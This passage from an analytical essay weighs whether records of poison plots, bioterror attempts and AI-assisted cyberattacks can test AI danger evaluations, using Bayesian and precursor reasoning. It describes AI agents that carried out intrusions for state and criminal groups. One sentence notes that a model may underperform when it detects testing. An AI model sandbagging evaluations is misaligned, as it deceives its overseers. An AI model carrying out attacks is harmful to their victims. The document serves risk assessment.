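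How often events happen matters, as well as how easily people see them. GovAI's figures for intent imply two or three serious attempts a year worldwide, nearly all of them failures. At 2.5 attempts a year, with a 20% chance of hearing about each (d = 0.2), we should expect to hear of one in two years, and the chance of hearing of none is 37%. Under the same model without AI, the chance of two years with no known epidemic is 99.7%. Failed attempts are hard to see, but they would be so much more common than epidemics that hearing of none is better evidence about how many people are trying.

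The formula probably overstates what silence shows, in part because it assumes that each attempt is discovered independently of the others. A government that keeps one foiled plot secret may keep them all secret. Suppose there is an 80% chance that every failed attempt stays hidden and a 20% chance that all of them come out. Each attempt still has a 20% chance of becoming known, but with an average of one attempt a year, the chance of two years with no known attempt is 83%, rather than the 67% the formula gives.

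The formula also uses the same chance of discovery for recent and old events. The poisoning in The Dalles took a year to be identified as an attack. If that delay were normal, any attack after December 2025 that was disguised as an outbreak would still be missing from the record, and only the first eight of the 20 months since spring 2025 would count in full. A spectacular attack, such as a gas release in a city, would appear in the record at once.

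### Reasons to report an AI link

People can also overstate AI's role, since several of those who report these cases have reasons to mention AI even when it made no difference. For the police, a suspect's chat history is vivid evidence of planning, and mentioning it publicly may pressure companies to share more data. News organisations know that a chatbot turns a local crime into an international story. In the Montreal case, ICCT singled out the alleged use of AI as especially noteworthy when very little else was public.

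Publishing cases of misuse shows that an AI company is watching, and can support the rules it would like to see. But companies also have reasons to keep the worst cases quiet, because a case in which a chatbot helped somebody kill people would be embarrassing and might bring lawsuits. Suspects and former militants may also exaggerate how much AI helped, the suspects because a chatbot is convenient to blame.

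Many people are ready to announce an AI link, which probably inflates the list of AI-assisted attacks and is one reason to exclude cases like the smart glasses in New Orleans. The same readiness makes the lack of reported chemical and biological cases stronger evidence that there were none. If someone with a long chatbot history committed a mass poisoning, the AI link would almost certainly make headlines once police had searched the attacker's laptop. The chance of discovering AI's part in a large attack is therefore probably well above half if police have caught the perpetrator.

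The same eagerness is a reason to treat early reports of any such attack with caution. The attacker's questions to a chatbot are likely to become public before its answers, as they did in several of the bombing cases. Those reports would then call the attack AI-enabled when the evidence showed only that the attacker had used a chatbot.

### Catastrophes that leave no witnesses

Better policing can't reveal a past event that would have left no one alive to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this blind spot biases risk estimates based on the historical record.

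In their simplest model, a catastrophe has a probability P of happening in some past period, and humanity has a probability Q of surviving it. We know that humanity survived. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the catastrophe happened, given that we are here to ask, is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). Dividing the true probability P by this figure gives what they call the overconfidence parameter:

(1 − P + PQ)/Q

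Their example is a huge volcanic eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. If such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it, the parameter is 5.5, meaning that the true probability is 5.5 times what survivors would infer from their own past. As Q, the chance of survival, approaches zero, the parameter grows without limit, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no basis for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

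Ćirković and colleagues use this against a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe. In 1983 the physicist Piet Hut and Martin Rees, the astronomer who later made the bet about bioterror, pointed out that the Earth and the Moon had survived natural collisions at much higher energies for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković's team replies that if such a collision could destroy the planet, every observer would still be on a planet that had survived.

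Thomas (2024) rejects this reasoning in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Thomas imagines Jack, who lives late in a long line of generations and looks for past eruptions in the geological record. The line's long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare. But histories with few eruptions are the most likely to leave survivors, so given that Jack is alive, the record probably contains fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. According to Thomas, these effects cancel, and the rate Jack finds is a good guide to the true rate.

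The figure of 5.5 comes from considering only the second effect. If Jack knew that the chance of an eruption was one in two per period, and that none had been fatal, he should expect to find eruptions in about one period in 11. But finding them in one period in 11 doesn't imply that the chance is one in two. Once Jack knows how many eruptions there were, he learns nothing more about how often they happen from the fact that none had been fatal.

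Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the same record. She would exist whatever had happened on Earth, so no selection effect applies to her. She should conclude that the rate is close to the observed frequency. Jack has essentially the same evidence as Jill, and the fact that he could not have seen a fatal eruption in his past doesn't change what he should infer from it.

This reply is persuasive, but it depends on the premise that people should match their beliefs to the known chances even when an event affects how many people will exist. Thomas expects some readers to disagree with this premise, and some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world would give a different answer.

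The dispute hardly matters for the attacks that AI developers test for. Ćirković and colleagues write mainly about natural hazards, and note that deep history is generally a poor source on man-made ones. More importantly, their formula gives almost no bias when nearly everyone survives. The overconfidence parameter, which is the true probability divided by the estimate, can never exceed 1/Q, where Q is the chance that humanity survives the event. The average epidemic in GovAI's model would kill about 0.03% of humanity. Even if Q stands for the chance that any one person survives, it is 0.9997, so the true probability can be at most 0.03% higher than the estimate. That would raise an estimate of 1.05% a year to 1.0503%. For an epidemic that killed one person in ten, the correction would be at most about 11%.

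## Do smaller attacks and cyberattacks test the proxies better?

Catastrophes are too rare to show within a few years whether tests of dangerous capability are any good. *Precursors* are events short of a mass-casualty attack, such as failed attempts, foiled plots and small attacks. They happen more often than catastrophes, and should become more frequent if the danger is real. There are few biological precursors, and the public hears of only some of them. Cyberattacks happen every day and leave records, so researchers can check what happened after AI models got alarming scores on cyber tests.

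### What a count of common events can show

Suppose people attempted some kind of attack ten times a year before AI, and a risk claim implies that AI has doubled this to 20. If attempts are independent, the chance of k attempts in a year when the average is m is m^k e^(−m)/k!. Dividing the chance for m = 20 by the chance for m = 10 gives a likelihood ratio of 2^k e^(−10). A year with ten attempts gives a ratio of 0.05, which lowers a 50% probability that attempts have doubled to 4%. A year with 20 gives a ratio of 48, which raises it to 98%. The probability stays near 50% only if the count is around 14 or 15.

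Suppose that one attempt in a thousand ends in catastrophe, with or without AI. The expected number of catastrophes a year is then 0.01 under one claim and 0.02 under the other, and a year without one lowers the same 50% probability to 49.75%. It would take about 307 years without a catastrophe to provide as much evidence as one year with ten attempts.

This advantage shrinks if most attempts stay hidden. If the public hears of one attempt in five, the claims predict two and four known attempts a year, and a year with two lowers the probability of the claim that predicts four from 50% to only 35%. A change in the detection rate is a bigger problem. If investigators start finding 40% of attempts instead of 20%, the number of known attempts doubles even though the actual number hasn't changed. AI companies have only recently begun to look for misuse of their models, so some of the growth in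 known cases is bound to come from better detection.

### Following the steps toward an attack

Nuclear engineers use a method called precursor analysis for disasters that are too rare to count. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has reviewed incidents at reactors and estimated how likely each one was to lead to core damage. To apply the method to AI, an analyst lists the steps toward an attack and writes down what should happen at each step if the hazard proxy is right. The analyst has to do this before checking the records, because almost any record can be made to fit a theory afterwards.

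Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six steps, each with its own main barrier. The table combines the two steps that depend most on practical skill and adds what we should expect to see if AI gives novices real help.

| Step | Main barrier | Expected change | Where it would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Information | More people asking, and better plans | Chat records, seized devices |
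| Getting materials | Physical, plus suppliers' checks | More suspicious orders from people with no laboratory | Refused orders, tips to police |
| Laboratory work | Practical skill | More attempts that get past the early stages | Evidence from arrests and accidents |
| Release | Physical and operational | More small or failed releases | Health and police records |
| Avoiding detection | Institutions | Fewer attempts caught early | Cases that emerge only later |

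If AI also helped attackers hide, as in the last row, the number of known plots could stay flat while the total number rose.

The analyst also has to watch every route through a step. Anterola and colleagues point out that an attacker has several ways to obtain material or to release it, and needs only one to work. If the routes are independent, the chance of getting through the step is 1 − ∏(1 − p), where p is the chance of success by each route. With three routes at 10% each, the chance is 27%. A count that covers only one route could fall simply because attackers had moved to another.

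Chatbots mostly help with information, so the planning row should change first. More people could then plan attacks without more people being able to carry them out, because the additional planners would all fail at the laboratory work. How far a foiled plot got is therefore the most useful thing to know about it.

Test results are similarly split. Models have reached the ceiling on long written questions about planning, but results for the whole process are much less clear. According to Anterola and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores for written protocols 1.82-fold in Anthropic's trials, and Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold, just under the doubling Anthropic had set as its warning sign. Reviewers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the dip could be noise. A model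 may also perform below its ability if it detects that it is being tested.

### Which biological precursors get counted?

Poison plots are the easiest to count. More than 40 ricin plots and incidents have been recorded since the late 1970s, a little under one a year, so even these are too rare to reveal a doubling soon. At that rate, we would expect about 1.4 in the 20 months since a model first outscored most virologists, or about 2.8 if AI had doubled the rate. A count of exactly two would be about equally probable in either case.

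The quality of the attempts could be more informative than their number. In *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, Alexe (2026) attributes the lack of mass casualties from ricin to the crude, very impure preparations that most perpetrators made. Suppose that one in 20 past attempts was competent. If that rate had not changed, the chance that at least three of the next five would be competent is about one in 860, so a handful of cases would be enough to show a change.

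One recent case suggests what such evidence would look like. In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat broke up an alleged plot in which a doctor had turned his flat into a makeshift laboratory to produce ricin. He had used search engines and at least one chatbot to look up chemicals and suppliers. Investigators concluded that he had not yet isolated the poison. By this account, he used AI in the planning but stalled at the laboratory work, despite his medical training. This is a single case, and he might have succeeded with more time.

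Orders that fail DNA suppliers' safety checks are another possible precursor. The raw number would be hard to interpret, because legitimate researchers' orders also fail these checks and the number grows whenever the industry grows or the rules get stricter. It would be more useful to count only the stopped orders from customers who could give no good reason for them.

Blocked accounts have the same problem, since most people whose biology questions a filter stops are probably students or scientists. Anthropic's search found about 35 research efforts linked to adversarial state institutions, but it covered only 30 days and can't show a trend. If the company repeated the search with the same method and found 70, chance would be a very poor explanation for the increase. Repeating it every year would therefore be informative and take little effort, though it would still count state scientists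 rather than the lone novices who cause most of the concern.

None of these figures compares the years before capable chatbots with the years since. The ricin total covers almost five decades without a yearly breakdown, and the counts of chemical and biological attacks that researchers use for base rates end in 2021 or earlier. Police forces and suppliers may well have better numbers.

### Do small events predict large ones?

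Small events can have different causes from large ones, in which case counting them is little help in predicting a catastrophe. When the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people, it had gone seven years without an injury that kept a worker off the job. Its good record on slips and falls was no evidence that the pressure in the well was under control. Ricin plots could mislead us in the same way, because ricin doesn't spread from person to person, many poisoners have a particular victim in mind, and making a poison takes different skills from making a virus.

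This is a good argument against forecasting large attacks by multiplying the number of small ones, but precursor analysis uses a small event only as evidence about a step that the large event shares. On the rig, the precursors to watch were abnormal pressure readings. For an engineered epidemic, the closest equivalent would be an untrained person caught with a virus they had produced, even if they had harmed nobody.

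Poison plots have less in common with an epidemic, but they can still be evidence against the strong claim that chatbots could guide a beginner through making a virus. If that claim were true, chatbots should also help with simpler laboratory work, and poisoners should be getting better at it. If poisoners with access to good models keep producing crude material, the claim looks doubtful. If they improve, that would be much weaker evidence for the claim, because a virus is so much harder to make.

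### From test scores to break-ins

A cybersecurity test can closely resemble a real attack, because both happen on computers. Anterola and colleagues regard a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network as the best public measure of what a model can do from start to finish.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
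| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-4o had a tenth of the computing budget of the other models. Increasing the budget tenfold improved results by at most 59%, so the smaller budget explains little of the difference.

Attackers used AI in real cyberattacks before any model had completed the full attack on the simulated network. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude did most of the work, people made a few key decisions, and a small number of the attacks succeeded. Opus 4.5, released the same month, completed an average of 11 of the simulated attack's 32 steps and never finished it. Anterola and colleagues propose that stricter safeguards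 should begin once a model can complete the whole simulated attack. Under that rule, they would have begun in April 2026, at least five months after the campaign.

The test missed this because it measured a model working alone, whereas the attackers had people who could step in and could choose weaker targets. The virology exams seem to have overstated the danger, since models with excellent scores didn't raise the share of novices who finished the core tasks in the Active Site laboratory. A hazard proxy can evidently understate or overstate the danger, depending on who uses the model and for what.

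In May 2026 Google reported that it had, for the first time, found an attacker using a "zero-day" exploit it believed had been developed with AI. A zero-day exploit targets a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google's discovery may have prevented that. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) explains that Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, including comments that explained too much and an invented severity rating. This is decent evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that the attacker needed one.

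According to Anthropic, the methods of the November campaign had spread by September 2026 to every class of attacker it investigated. Its cases run from December 2025 to August 2026, and in most of them AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack while people chose the targets and looked through the stolen data. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations and had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations, and one of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a month. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters took login credentials from more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

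These are the most notable cases the company found, so they don't show how common such attacks are. They also don't show that AI was necessary. ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale before it had AI agents, and the two students were training in computing. Anthropic's best example of AI making a weak attacker strong is a lone French-speaking activist who broke into the systems of several political organisations and took about 140,000 records. The company says such a campaign would have required many skilled people a year earlier, but nobody has measured what the activist could have done without AI. Even so, the speed and the number of victims make it hard to believe that AI contributed little.

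### Recorded flaws and exploited flaws

Counts of software flaws provide a check that doesn't depend on an AI company's choice of cases. Researchers and companies record flaws in a shared catalogue, and security firms track which ones attackers have used. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 recorded flaws for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, more than double the 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI. Yet the share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed at about 1.4%.

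A steady share is less reassuring than it sounds, because if the total doubles, attackers are exploiting twice as many flaws. The 1.4% would mean about 1,400 exploited flaws if it applied to all 100,222, but that is probably too many. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives VulnCheck's figure for the first half of the year as 495, and Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several catalogues, listed 674 after eight months. The monthly pace had hardly changed, so the 1.4% reported in November may be the half-year figure repeated.

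Over a longer period the share has fallen. It was 2.7% in late 2023 and, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), 1.9% in the first half of 2025. Part of that decline may be an artefact of how vulnerabilities are recorded. Zero Day Clock does not calculate such a share because more organisations may now issue catalogue numbers, which would raise the recorded total even if attackers' behaviour had not changed.

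Counting exploited flaws directly is better, but the security firms disagree about that count too. VulnCheck's count of 495 was 10% higher than in the previous half-year, while recorded flaws rose by 45%. A 10% rise on a count of about 450 could be due to chance. Rapid7, another security firm, found that newly exploited flaws held roughly steady at 40 in the second quarter of 2026, although disclosures of serious flaws had doubled in a year.

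Greig (2026), writing for The Record, reports that Google counted 141 software flaws disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by 67%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Google links the rise to attackers who quickly exploit flaws that are already public, perhaps by having AI compare the software before and after a fix. In one case an AI research agent found a flaw, and six groups of attackers were exploiting it within a week of its disclosure.

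VulnCheck also finds that the typical delay between a flaw's publication and its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. A surge of new flaws could lower that figure even if attackers were no quicker. The number exploited within a month of publication was about 200, as in the two previous years. Garrity concludes that AI's effect has been real but modest, and warns that evidence of exploitation often arrives late. VulnCheck sells advice on which flaws matter most, so it has a commercial interest in finding that few do, but Rapid7's count supports the same conclusion.

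Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%. This is better evidence about defenders than about attackers, because the count includes only flaws that somebody chose to disclose, and an attacker who finds a flaw with AI has good reason to keep it secret.

These counts and Anthropic's cases can both be right. Most of the ShinyHunters break-ins began with stolen passwords or access keys, which don't appear in a catalogue of software flaws. Anthropic thinks AI's help throughout an attack matters more than its ability to find flaws in bulk. VulnCheck's numbers are good evidence against a surge in newly exploited flaws by mid-2026, but they don't measure whether intrusions have become faster or more damaging.

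The cyber tests therefore measured capability reasonably well. Scores for multi-step attacks rose, and attackers used models for such attacks, so the scores were not an artefact of the laboratory. But anyone who predicted from these scores that exploitation would grow as fast as the discovery of flaws has so far been wrong.

How much harm AI has added is much less certain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year, nearly three quarters of it from low-skill crimes such as phishing. They describe their inputs as largely their own assumptions, and they leave out AI's help to defenders. An increase of $68 billion would be too small to detect when the total is this uncertain.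 Losses reported to the FBI are more precise, at $16.6 billion in 2024, but they cover only a fraction of the harm.

### How far does this carry over to biology?

Anterola and colleagues argue that cybersecurity differs in kind from biology because people can use observed frequencies to estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm from each success, and to correct wrong estimates. In biology, they write, nobody can observe these quantities because sophisticated attacks are almost nonexistent, and questioning experts, however carefully, cannot replace the missing outcomes.

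The contrast is mostly right but overstated. Their own figures show that harm is poorly measured in cybersecurity too, and the record includes some attempted biological attacks, though no successful ones. A few dozen poison plots and failed efforts to obtain an agent can't validate a forecast of an epidemic, but they can count against a claim that thousands of people are trying, or that beginners now find the laboratory work easy.

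The cyber record shows that people who already want to attack will adopt a useful model quickly, sometimes before the tests detect the danger, which is a concern for anyone relying on attackers to respond slowly or cautiously. But hacking is profitable and attracts many people. A hacker can also fail a hundred times in an afternoon and lose almost nothing, while a failed biological experiment can take weeks and may injure the person doing it. Rapid adoption by thieves and spies is therefore weak evidence that anyone will use AI to start an epidemic.

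The comparison with cyberattacks is closest for the parts of a biological project done on a computer, such as planning, design and analysis. A model that scores well on those tasks can probably help with them, just as models that did well on simulated networks helped with real ones. The comparison fails for laboratory work, because the cyber record includes nothing like it. Anterola and colleagues expect that difference to shrink as AI systems learn to run laboratory equipment, so they treat the physical barriers as a protection that works for now but needs monitoring.
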